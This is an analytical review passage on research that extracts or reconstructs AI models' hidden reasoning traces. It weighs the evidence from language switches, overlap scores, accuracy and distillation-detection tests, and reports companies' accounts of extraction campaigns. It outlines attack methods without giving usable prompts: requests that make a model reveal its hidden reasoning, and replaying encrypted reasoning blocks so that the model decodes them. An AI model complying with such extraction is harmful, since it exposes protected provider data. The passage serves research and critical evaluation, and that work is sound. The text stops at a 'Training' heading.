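The most obvious alternative explanation is that the question prompted the switch. The model had just guessed that the problem came from a Chinese university, and a Chinese textbook is easiest to recall in Chinese. Lin and Jurgens found that models often switch languages to quote or translate material from the prompt, and Li and colleagues describe switches to English for technical terms. A model trained on that textbook might switch to Chinese whether it was copying an old trace or writing new reasoning.

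A language switch can't distinguish a replayed trace from a re-elicited one, because the same model writes both and should switch about equally often in each. The likelihood ratio should therefore be near 1. The corrosion passage could be genuine Gemini reasoning without being the reasoning the provider hid.

A model could also switch languages deliberately to imitate reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's traces and the stories about o1 thinking in Chinese have been public since January 2025. A newer model may have learned from such material that reasoning is supposed to include language switching. Nobody knows how often a model adds a foreign language when it imitates reasoning, but researchers could easily measure it.

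An extraction request that pushes for more text, or for text that looks less polished, could also lead a model to add digressions that weren't in the original trace. The request seems less likely to be the source of the Chinese, because the sample requests in the main text of the EchoCoT paper are in English and don't mention other languages.

The passage does count against one alternative, that the model wrote a tidy explanation for the user, because such an explanation probably wouldn't include a failed attempt to remember a homework book. But the failed attempt would be equally strong evidence if it were in English.

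### Why the absence of switching shows little

With the most favourable rates in the table, 98% of real traces and 99.9% of fabricated ones contain no language switch. If a text had a 50% chance of being real, finding no switch in it would lower that chance only to 49.5%. Hundreds of texts together would provide stronger evidence, but researchers would need to know the rates to interpret it.

A provider can also train a model not to switch languages, as DeepSeek tried to do. QwQ-32B-Preview switched on 77.4% of Chinese questions and its successor on 29.2%. Li and colleagues think this drop may reflect a new constraint on language. If a model were trained more strictly, even a perfect copy of its trace might contain no switching.

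Even when the true trace switches languages, an incomplete copy can easily miss it. DeepSeek-R1 switched on more than a quarter of the Chinese questions, yet only 0.38% of its tokens were in the other language. An extraction that leaves out a fifth of the trace, or translates as it copies, could lose every foreign word. Qu and colleagues mention switching only in the Gemini texts, but this is no reason to think their Claude texts are less authentic.

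### Self-talk and simulated searches

The extracted texts also have features that users seldom see in a finished answer. Qu and colleagues point to exclamations such as "Yes!" and "Correct!" and questions such as "Wait, is this true?" in examples from both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Self-talk is common in real traces, so finding it in an extracted text helps to rule out a polished explanation. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, for example, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered its work. But self-talk does little to rule out a good imitation, because it is the best-known feature of reasoning models and therefore the easiest to imitate. Any model trained on public traces can produce it, including one that reconstructs a trace from the answer, and the wording of an extraction request could encourage the same informal tone.

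In the simulated Google search, the model writes that it is searching, although it has no search tool and no results come back. An imitator is less likely to think of this than of writing "wait", so it may be better evidence of a real trace. But the same two rates are missing. If Gemini also writes simulated searches when it makes up reasoning, finding one doesn't show that the trace is real.

These features also tend to occur together. In the corrosion example, the simulated search leads to the guess about a Chinese university, which leads to the switch into Chinese. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would count much of the same evidence three times.

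### Clipped text from GPT-5

Panfilov and colleagues found a different style in OpenAI's models. Their main example is GPT-5's trace about an obscure chemistry topic. The decoded text often drops articles and subjects, as in "Need mechanism, history, worked example." It also repeats a word for no apparent reason ("We need need comply"). They call this reasoning illegible, although a reader can follow much of it. They say such text seems more common in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini, but they give no counts.

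This style is harder to explain as an attempt to please the user. Models learn to write grammatical answers, so reasoning made up to look convincing probably wouldn't leave out so many small words. But the decoding model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also comes from OpenAI and may reason in the same clipped style. If it sometimes wrote its own reasoning instead of copying GPT-5's, the result could look much the same. The repeated "need" could also be a copying error.

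### Why published excerpts are a better yardstick

Panfilov and colleagues compare the odd features of the GPT-5 text with those in excerpts that Schoen and colleagues published in 2025. Officially published excerpts like these are useful because their source is known. Without them, a reader has to judge an extracted text by whether it "sounds like" a model thinking, an impression that comes mostly from models with public traces.

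Such impressions can lead readers to reject real traces or accept fake ones. DeepSeek trained R1 early on with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, so the style of its traces reflects one developer's choice. A reader who knew only those traces might dismiss the GPT-5 text as a garbled copy. They might also readily accept a fluent imitation full of "wait" and "let me check", because the imitator has learned from the same public traces. A genuine OpenAI excerpt with dropped words and odd phrasing shows that garbled text can be real, and it makes readers less likely to mistake a fluent imitation for a trace from one of OpenAI's models.

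The comparison is only a remark in a figure caption, which doesn't report how similar the texts are. Researchers also tend to publish the strangest passages, so excerpts can show that a style exists but not how common it is. Excerpts from one model are less useful for judging another, even one from the same company. Once they are public, later models can also learn to imitate them.

A fairer test would count specific features, such as sentences without a subject, in the official excerpts, the extracted texts, the same model's ordinary answers and the decoding model's own reasoning. If the extracted GPT-5 text resembled the official excerpts much more closely than it resembled GPT-5.6 Luna's own reasoning, the style would be good evidence that the text came from GPT-5. Resemblance between models from different companies raises separate questions about training.

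### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have counted language switches in native, extracted and fabricated traces of the same open model. Many of the necessary texts probably exist already, since Qu and colleagues have true, extracted and reconstructed traces for the same questions from their three open models, as well as texts from the deletion control. A study would need to count switches separately for each type of fabricated text, because a reconstruction by another model may switch languages less often than new reasoning by the target.

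Li and colleagues' method is suitable for counting language switches. They remove mathematical notation and other material that belongs to no particular language, then use the characters to tell English from Chinese. The same approach would work for Russian and Japanese, which also use different scripts. Lin and Jurgens used automatic language identification, which covers more languages but misclassified about 6% of whole texts in their check. That error rate could obscure a true switching rate of 0.5%.

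The main difficulty is collecting enough traces that switch languages. At a rate of 0.5%, the 660 questions that Qu and colleagues used would yield about three such native traces, far too few for a comparison. Asking the same questions in Chinese would yield about 180 at DeepSeek-R1's rate. That would be enough to test whether fabricated reasoning also switches languages, but the resulting ratio wouldn't apply to English questions, which would need thousands of traces.

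An open model also allows a stricter test than comparing rates, because researchers can see where the true trace switches languages. If the extracted text has the same Chinese phrase at the same point, and new runs on the same question don't, the phrase almost certainly came from that trace.

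## How close are prompted or reconstructed traces to the model's own reasoning?

An extraction request can change the reasoning it is meant to recover. The model might plan how to present its working, check it more carefully or write less of it. EchoCoT targets the trace a model writes after reading the request, which may not match the one it would have written otherwise. As evidence that the request does little damage, Qu and colleagues report that 84.2% to 93.0% of final answers, depending on the model and method, agreed with those the models gave without it.

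### Why equal answers don't imply equal traces

Different reasoning can reach the same answer, as in the pens example, and native runs often do this. GLM-5.2 solved an average of 89.9% of the mathematics problems that Luo and colleagues used to collect native traces. If the model solves a problem with probability p, two independent runs both solve it with probability p², and the average of p² is never lower than the square of the average p. Two native runs on the same problem should therefore both reach the correct answer at least about 81% of the time (0.899²), even though the wording of their traces barely overlaps.

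An 81% match is nearly the rate at which EchoCoT's answers agree without an extraction request. High agreement shows that the request doesn't badly disrupt the model's problem-solving, but not that the model reasoned the same way, particularly on easy questions, where almost any sensible approach leads to the same answer.

### Comparing three traces from one model

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of their example-based request more directly by comparing the native trace, the internal trace written under the request, and the visible text. The table gives the average ROUGE-L between each pair on OpenThoughts questions. It also gives the rate of matching answers, which the researchers use to check whether the request changed the model's behaviour.

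| Model | Trace under request and visible text | Native trace and trace under request | Native trace and visible text | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.337 | 0.322 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.328 | 0.292 | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.088 | 39.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.255 | 0.370 | 0.222 | 35.6% |
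| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.421 | 0.355 | 15.8% |

In four of the six models, the visible text is fairly close to the internal trace from the same session and much further from the native trace. The difference is clearest in Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 0.621 for the same-session trace and 0.158 for the native one. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.869 and 0.321. Reporting only the higher score would make it look as if the researchers had nearly recovered the model's ordinary reasoning.

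The last column gives another reason not to use matching answers as evidence of similar traces. Gemma-4-31B's requested traces were the closest to its native traces, but its answers matched least often. Qwen3-235B-A22B's answers matched most often, though its traces were among the least similar. The match rates are low for every model, possibly because the comparison was strict about format, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves.

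Some of the gap between the native trace and the trace under the request is ordinary variation between runs. Lu and colleagues don't report how similar two native traces from the same model are, so we can't tell how much of the gap the request causes. The best available evidence is a comparison of two requests to Qwen3-14B. Overlap with the native trace was 0.397 when the model was simply asked to repeat its reasoning and 0.337 when the request included examples. In another of their comparisons, the figures were 0.381 and 0.373. The examples therefore seem to have little extra effect, at least for this model.

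#### Does the visible text come from its own session?

The figures for the visible text are less consistent. For Qwen3-14B, Lu and colleagues report four values in different tables for the overlap between the visible text and the trace produced under the request: 0.482, 0.618, 0.730 and 0.197. They calculated the 0.618 on complete traces, so the 0.482 may be lower because the texts were shortened. Lu and colleagues don't explain the other differences.

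The most important control compares the visible text with internal traces from other sessions on the same question. That overlap was 0.181, almost as high as the 0.197 overlap with the trace from the same session. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.191 and 0.209. If the visible text were largely a copy of its own session's trace, the gap should be much wider.

The researchers also checked how often a text matched its own session better than any other. By ROUGE-L, about a third of the texts from each model did. The researchers don't say how many sessions each text was compared with, and if there were three, guessing would also be right a third of the time. The highest rate by any measure was 47.3%. The texts may contain a little session-specific information, but this test gives little support for calling them copies.

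One published example does look like copying. The model was asked for the chance of picking a pink tie from a box of 20 ties. Whole paragraphs of the visible text match the internal trace from that session, while the native trace contains the same calculation in different words. The visible text also omits a passage in which the model rechecks its total. It is therefore an accurate guide to the calculation in the native trace, but not to the wording or the checking.

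### How much overlap is possible without the hidden trace?

The similarity between two native traces is a useful baseline for judging other overlap scores. Luo and colleagues had the same two open models write text in a user-visible field with native reasoning switched off. They then compared that text's similarity to native traces with the baseline.

| Model and measure | Two native traces | Native trace and visible-field text |
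|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ROUGE-L | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shared five-word sequences | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| GLM-5.2, shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| GLM-5.2, ROUGE-L | 0.196 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.2, shared five-word sequences | 0.019 | 0.008 |

DeepSeek's visible-field text resembles a native trace almost as closely as a second native trace does, and GLM's resembles one somewhat less closely. Both are typically about 40% longer than the native traces. The resemblance is good evidence that the visible field draws out the models' usual kind of reasoning, but not that the models copied anything.

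Luo and colleagues argue that it would be hard to match accuracy, wording and structure all at once without reproducing the underlying reasoning. To compare structure, they had a language model sort each piece of reasoning into categories such as planning, exploring and verifying, and found that the mix of categories was broadly similar. But any competent attempt by the same model at the same question would probably match in all three ways. A comparison with traces from a different model would show how much of the similarity comes from the question alone.

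Reconstruction shows how high scores can go without access to the trace. In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, the model that reconstructed the traces was trained only on traces from a much weaker model than the target, DeepSeek-R1.

| Information given | Average length (true traces: 6,131 tokens) | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and summary | 4,972 tokens | 52.76 | 24.84 |
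| Question and answer only | 5,434 tokens | 49.01 | 21.73 |

These scores are out of 100. The summary, the only input taken directly from the hidden trace, adds less than four points of Token F1. A text composed without it reaches a Token F1 of 49.01 and 89% of the true length. Its ROUGE-L is about the same as for the pairs of native traces in the previous table, although the models and questions were different.

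The scores rise further if the composing model has been trained on DeepSeek-R1's own traces for other questions. Token F1 is then 57.08 without a summary and 64.42 with one, according to the results table, though the accompanying text gives 58.00 for the second figure. These traces are still reconstructions, by a model that has only learned how DeepSeek-R1 tends to reason. When Qu and colleagues tested the same kind of reconstruction, it never reached near-verbatim recovery, so moderate scores like these don't show that the method is approaching a copy.

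Scores for meaning are also hard to interpret, because two correct solutions to a problem often need the same steps. Lu and colleagues compared visible text with Qwen3-14B's native trace using Step F1, which counts equivalent reasoning steps. Text from the request with examples scored 0.942, while text from the plain request scored 0.907.

### What accuracy shows

On proprietary models, Luo and colleagues couldn't compare the visible-field text with a native trace, so they measured how well the models solved problems. Each cell below gives the percentage correct without reasoning, with the visible field, and with native reasoning at high effort. GPT-6 Astra has no first figure because its native reasoning can't be switched off.

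| Model | Competition mathematics (80 questions) | Humanity's Last Exam (100 questions) | LiveCodeBench (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 / 85.0 / 86.3 | 24 / 27 / 33 | 58 / 82 / 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5 / 81.3 / 77.5 | 17 / 22 / 21 | 52 / 77 / 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 / 91.3 / 97.5 | 13 / 23 / 25 | 47 / 90 / 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – / 93.8 / 97.5 | – / 32 / 35 | – / 89 / 92 |

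The visible field brought accuracy close to the native level in nearly every case. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20 of the 80 mathematics problems without reasoning, 73 with the visible field and 78 with native reasoning. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, where the visible field raised accuracy by only three points, compared with nine for native reasoning.

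Sol almost certainly used the visible trace to work out its answers, rather than writing it afterwards as an explanation. A trace written afterwards couldn't have raised Sol's score from 25.0% to 91.3%.

A prompted trace is still a different text from the one the model would have written natively, and it depends on the wording of the request. With one wording, Sol scored 81.3% in mathematics and used 1,940 tokens on average, close to its native reasoning at low effort (78.8% and 1,599 tokens). With another, it scored 91.3% and used 3,481 tokens, close to medium effort (92.5% and 3,403 tokens). Native reasoning at high effort took 5,526 tokens. Since a change of wording can nearly double the length of a trace, a prompted trace can't simply be treated as Sol's native reasoning.

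Luo and colleagues also gave the traces to other models, without the final answers that followed, and these models often did almost as well as the one that wrote the traces. This suggests the traces are useful, but many of the models may just have copied the answer from the trace. The correct answer appeared explicitly in Astra's traces for 73 of the 80 mathematics problems.

### What can be inferred from Astra's shorter traces

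GPT-6 Astra wrote far less in the visible field than the other models. Luo and colleagues infer that it works out elementary steps internally, writes down only the crucial steps and moves more directly toward a solution. In one chemistry problem, Astra adds 48, 18 and 36 valence electrons without first showing how many each element contributes, while Sol and Opus 4.8 include this step.

The researchers compared whole solutions by having a language model turn each trace into a tree of reasoning steps, with branches for alternatives and repeated work. In mathematics, Astra's trees had a median of 27 nodes, compared with 60 for Sol, 96 for Opus 4.8 and 136 for Sonnet 5. Astra's trees were also narrower but about as deep, which is consistent with trying fewer alternatives before reaching the answer.

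The basic claim that Astra reasons in fewer tokens doesn't depend on the visible field. When the models used native reasoning on the same mathematics problems, the providers reported an average of 2,903 tokens for Astra, 5,526 for Sol, 24,087 for Opus 4.8 and 27,846 for Sonnet 5. Differences between the companies' tokenizers couldn't explain gaps as large as those between Astra and the Claude models. Luo and colleagues also point out that OpenAI describes Astra as less likely to put its reasoning into words.

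The visible field may exaggerate the difference, however. The next table divides each model's output with the visible field by its native reasoning tokens.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 67% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 101% | 105% |

Astra's visible output is the shortest relative to its own native reasoning on all three tests, and the traces themselves are even shorter because the output counts include the final answer. At least some of this brevity therefore seems to come from the experiment, possibly because Astra ran with native reasoning at its lowest setting, while the native counts come from high effort. A trace with 28% of the usual tokens is a poor guide to which steps Astra normally writes down.

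Astra's average visible output in mathematics also varied with the wording of the request, from 594 to 1,755 tokens across three versions. With the wording that produced the least visible text, Astra used an average of 1,386 native reasoning tokens as well, which left much of its working hidden. The researchers chose the wording that produced the most visible text. With that version, Astra averaged about 14 native reasoning tokens, and 94% of the runs reported none.

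So with that wording, most of the missing steps were not in a hidden trace. Astra might have done them in the internal computation that produces each token, as Luo and colleagues suggest, or it might have recalled a familiar result, guessed or skipped a check. The text looks the same in each case. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller tree doesn't by itself mean less internal computation. Their results are good evidence about what Astra writes in this setting, but much weaker evidence about the computation it doesn't write out.

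### Useful for training without being authentic

Training results show that a trace's usefulness is only loosely related to its authenticity. Lu and colleagues trained the same small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on several kinds of text derived from Qwen3-14B. The scores are percentages.

| Training text | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | JEE mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 2.2 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
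| Answers only | 25.5 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 |
| Summaries | 69.3 | 8.9 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| Reconstructed traces | 72.0 | 20.0 | 23.9 | 2.6 |
| Visible text, correct answers only | 75.8 | 13.3 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| True internal traces | 70.3 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 14.7 |

The true traces are not always the most useful. They are best only on JEE mathematics, where they lead by a wide margin. The visible text is best on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, and the reconstructed traces are best on AIME 2025 but very poor for programming.

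Some of these differences are fragile. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the researchers picked the best version of each student using the same tests they report. For this row, they also kept only visible texts with correct answers. Without that filter, the MATH500 score was 72.4, barely above the untrained student. Their headline result, that visible text was on average 2.09 times as effective as answers alone, depends heavily on how badly answer-only training hurt the student's math performance.

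Zhang and colleagues found similar reversals with DeepSeek-R1. A Llama student scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on traces reconstructed without summaries, compared with 59.6% after training on the true traces. The model that wrote these reconstructions had been trained on R1's own traces for other questions. The researchers suggest that true traces contain dead ends and backtracking, while a model that already has the answer writes a more direct solution. If they're right, the reconstructed traces were better training data because they were less faithful to R1's reasoning.

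Even with the weaker composing model, reconstructed traces raised a Qwen student's score on JEEBench from 28.3% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for the true traces. Its MATH500 score hardly changed, going from 71.2% to 71.8%.

Their experiment on GPT-5.4 mini also leaves unclear where the student's improvement comes from. The Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on traces reconstructed with DeepSeek-R1's help. It got the same score when trained directly on R1's own traces, so GPT-5.4 mini may have contributed nothing to that result. When the weak model helped reconstruct the traces, the student scored 31.6%, compared with 19.7% when trained directly on the weak model's traces. GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries probably did contribute here, but OpenAI had chosen to release those texts.

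Lu and colleagues limit the study in their main text to open-weight models, but an appendix adds a test on Gemini 3.5 Flash. After a larger student was trained on Gemini's visible text, its scores rose from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500 and from 41.0% to 56.6% on JEE mathematics. The researchers had no true Gemini traces for comparison, so the result shows only that the visible text helped the student.

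An authentic trace is also not always useful. Luo and colleagues tested models on reading another model's reasoning and found that weaker models benefited less from Astra's compact traces than stronger models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 wrong answers after reading them, and in 15 of those cases the trace had stated the right answer. Reading a trace isn't the same as training on it, but the result shows that a trace's value depends partly on the model that receives it.

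Wang and colleagues have so far produced no evidence that RECAST, their answer-only reconstruction method, yields useful or faithful traces. They report a complete run on one MATH500 question, which produced a 1,297-token trace. They also report successful runs on OpenAI and Google models, but give no measurements for them. They say that they make no claim about large-scale results and that the single run only checks that the software works.

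RECAST also sets the order of the stages and a minimum length in advance, so neither is evidence about the target's reasoning. Wang and colleagues plan a larger study of student accuracy, faithfulness and cost. To measure faithfulness, they would need to include an open model, where they could compare the composed traces with the true ones and with fresh native traces for the same questions.

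## Do leaked traces show that one model was trained on another?

A model trained on the reasoning of another company's model may pick up that model's phrasing habits, and outsiders can look for them by comparing its text with recovered traces. Panfilov and colleagues did this in an appendix, using replayed traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol that they could check only by length. They looked for signs of these two models in several open-weight models, chiefly Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found some, but write that the analysis "cannot causally establish distillation".

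### The logic of the test

Researchers can write the first few words of an open-weight model's reasoning and let the model continue. A model trained on Opus's reasoning has learned what usually follows an Opus opening, so a few words may prompt it to continue in Opus's style. A model not trained on such text should continue in more or less its usual style.

Any language model tends to continue in the style it is given, so Panfilov and colleagues also tried openings from the model's own earlier reasoning and from other open models. They ran the same tests on models from other developers, including Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines.

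### Answers after an Opus opening

The clearest effect was on the visible answers. The researchers gave Kimi K3 and Inkling 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half in science and mathematics. They started each model's reasoning with the first 1% of the Opus trace, often only four or five tokens, and the model wrote the rest, including the whole answer.

They then measured how many sequences of one to three tokens each answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. For each question, they took the closest match in batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers and averaged the four results, so the scores are higher than a typical single answer would get. Each table cell gives the overlap without the opening, then with it.

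| Model answering | Source of opening and comparison answer | Science and mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Kimi K3's overlap with Opus rose on 29 of the 30 questions. After correcting for eight comparisons, only the two changes in the first row remain statistically significant, both by a wide margin. The size of the effect varied a lot between questions. On a geometry problem, four tokens ("This is a known") raised the closest match from 0.18 to 0.80, while on a question about a Beatles song the closest match rose only from 0.37 to 0.43.

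The result is striking, but the first column shows that Kimi K3's ordinary answers were less like Opus's than Inkling's were, so K3 had more room to move closer. With the Opus opening, K3 scored 0.09 higher than Inkling in science and mathematics and 0.05 higher in other subjects. These gaps are considerably smaller than K3's own shifts of 0.15 and 0.09.

The control with Inkling openings doesn't test whether other openings would also push Kimi K3 toward Opus, because the researchers compared those answers with Inkling's and not with Opus's. The published examples suggest they might. Without a supplied opening, K3 often reasons in clipped notes ("We need derive") and answers in plain paragraphs. After an Opus opening, it tends to reason in fuller sentences and divide its answer under headings, as Opus does. One of these openings was just "We have a curve", which anyone might write, and the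 closest match still rose from 0.21 to 0.48. Scoring K3 against Opus after equally bland openings written by a person would show how much of the shift depends on the opening coming from Opus.

### Reasoning after four words

A separate test looked at the reasoning itself. Six open models each solved 90 problems, 78 from Codeforces and 12 from the AIME, four times, with and without a four-word opening. The Indian Express described this test in its report on the paper, but linked it to similar answers rather than the reasoning.

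Panfilov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two sets of traces apart by short sequences of characters. They report its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random trace from one set above a random trace from the other. A score of 1 means the sets are perfectly distinguishable, and 0.5 means the classifier is guessing. They also listed the 40 most characteristic phrases of each set and calculated the overlap:

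> Phrase overlap = (phrases on both lists) / (phrases on either list)

| Model | AUC against its own ordinary traces, with Opus opening | AUC against Opus, without → with opening | Phrase overlap with Opus, without → with opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.93 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0 → 0.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0 → 0.23 |
| Inkling | 0.70 | 0.98 or more throughout | 0.05 or less |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.63 | 0.98 or more throughout | 0.05 or less |
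| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.98 or more throughout | 0.05 or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.98 or more throughout | 0.05 or less |

Kimi K3's and GLM-5.2's traces became more like Opus's, but the classifier could still tell them apart from Opus's almost every time. The shared phrases are a handful of mannerisms, such as "hmm let me reconsider". Kimi K3's median trace also fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500 and GLM-5.2's from 17,600 to 7,800, compared with 1,100 for Opus. Four words can't specify how long to reason, so the shorter traces must come from something the models had already learned.

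An opening from the model's own earlier reasoning had almost no effect on style, which rules out the insertion itself as the cause of the style changes. Openings from other models are harder to interpret, because they can evidently change a model's style without making it imitate the source. Four words from Sol changed GLM-5.2's style more than the opening from Opus did (an AUC of 0.97 against its ordinary traces), but brought it no closer to Sol's.

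The result with Kimi K2.5 openings is the hardest to reconcile with a claim about Opus. These openings lowered the classifier's AUC for Kimi K3 against Opus from 0.99 to 0.96, slightly further than Opus's own opening did, so by this measure K3's drift toward Opus isn't specific to Opus openings. They also gave K3 a phrase overlap with Opus of 0.13 and cut its median length to 3,500 tokens. Those two measures favour Opus by a modest margin.

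Kimi K2.5 may not be a neutral control, though. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that when Moonshot released K2.5 in January, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. The article treats this as a sign of training on Anthropic's data. Yet K2.5 was one of the models that barely moved toward Opus when given an Opus opening. These two supposed signs of the same training conflict, so at least one of them is unreliable.

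Kimi K3's resemblance to Sol is different because part of it appears even without an opening. In ordinary use, 12 of K3's 40 characteristic phrases were also on Sol's list, including "perhaps", "likely" and "exact". With Sol openings of up to 16 words, K3's AUC against Sol fell from 0.96 to 0.89, the closest match in the test.

### How easily could a model reproduce the text?

If a model had memorised Opus's traces, it should sometimes write out a passage exactly. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by calculating the probability p that a model's next 16 tokens would match the target. The chance of at least one match in n attempts is then:

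> P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the rough number of attempts each model would need on the 30 exam questions. It includes a newer DeepSeek model than the style test did.

| Target text | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's reasoning, given its first 1% | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Opus's answer, given its whole trace | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | over 10¹⁴ | over 10¹⁴ |

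Needing ten billion attempts to produce 16 tokens is not evidence of memorised reasoning, as the researchers say. It doesn't rule out training either, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The results for the answers are more surprising. Kimi K3 is at least a billion times more likely than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash to produce the exact words of Opus's answer, even though all three were given the same trace.

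Most of this comes from the first few words of the trace. Kimi K3 would need about 400,000 attempts given only the first 1% of the Opus trace, and about 100,000 given all of it. With its own reasoning in the context instead, K3 would need roughly 13 orders of magnitude more attempts than with the full Opus trace. K3 seems to be switching to a style of answer it could already produce, more than copying details from the trace.

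On ten AIME problems, Kimi K3 could reproduce 16 tokens of Sol's visible answer in about 100 attempts after reading only its own reasoning. No other model could do so within 100 million attempts. Finding this resemblance doesn't require a leaked trace, because OpenAI shows Sol's answers to every user.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On 120 Codeforces problems, GLM-5.2 predicted reasoning from four consecutive Anthropic releases about as well as its own. But most of the models predicted other models' reasoning better than their own, so low perplexity can't identify which model another was trained on. Different companies hosted the models, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that this alone could have changed the figures substantially.

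### Other explanations

**Shared public data** is a weak explanation for the main result. The AIME and Codeforces problems are public, and models that learned from the same published solutions may word their own solutions similarly. But Inkling and the DeepSeek models presumably learned from much of the same material, and they didn't shift.

**Kimi K3 may have been trained on publicly posted model output.** People have published thousands of agent sessions that include Claude's visible replies, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used to return its reasoning in full. A developer could train on such text without extracting anything, and a model could also pick up Claude's style indirectly from another model's output. This explanation fits the answer results particularly well, since Opus's answers were never hidden. Kimi K3 would then have learned partly from Claude, but not from Opus 4.8's hidden traces.

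**Similar training methods.** Developers who reward short, correct reasoning may independently end up with models that write in clipped notes full of "likely" and "perhaps". This could explain some of Kimi K3's standing resemblance to Sol, but it doesn't easily explain why K3 can reproduce Sol's answers much more readily than any other model tested.

Some models may simply be more inclined than others to continue in the style of an opening. The effect of the Kimi K2.5 opening supports this. So does the effect of length on the drift, since GLM-5.2 moved toward Opus after a single word and changed little after eight. Panfilov and colleagues say the openings behave like cues, but a cue could bring out a style that the model learned from any source.

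The method has not been tested on a model whose teacher is known, so nobody knows how often it detects distillation or how often it raises a false alarm. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that open-weight developers also use distillation legitimately, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. Researchers could give a model like Olmo 3 openings from its documented teacher and from other models. If only the teacher's openings produced a shift, a shift in Kimi K3 would be much stronger evidence of distillation.

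### What the companies say happened

OpenAI and Anthropic have a different kind of evidence, because they can see the requests sent to their models. Their logs support, to very different degrees, the claims that someone tried to extract reasoning, that they got it, and that they trained a model on it. Press accounts tend not to separate these claims. The Indian Express, for example, reported the researchers as saying that Chinese developers may have used the same techniques to extract reasoning and then trained on it, although it also quoted the caveat about causation.

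#### Attempts

There is strong evidence of attempts to extract reasoning traces. OpenAI described a "coordinated campaign" in a blog post on 30 September, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the details. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, and OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor and didn't say how many of the users were linked to the company.

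In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distillation attacks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it counted more than 16 million exchanges across the three campaigns, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some corroboration from industry partners. AI News reported that the metadata from Moonshot's campaign of 3.4 million requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That campaign later turned to extracting and reconstructing reasoning traces.

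Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the largest figure, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

#### Success

OpenAI said the July requests were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. It could probably estimate one by comparing its models' outputs with their hidden reasoning. The rate matters because 16,000 complete traces would be about twice the number of questions in the training set for *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI confirmed that the attack paths reported by independent researchers were real, but that shows only that extraction was possible.

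Anthropic says Moonshot saved encrypted reasoning blocks from Claude's responses and had Claude turn them back into full reasoning in new sessions. By this account, Moonshot obtained replayed traces. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, which would yield re-elicited text. Anthropic also says an unnamed laboratory tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

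These claims are credible, since Panfilov and colleagues had already shown that replay worked on Claude. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't examine its logs or the recovered text.

#### Training

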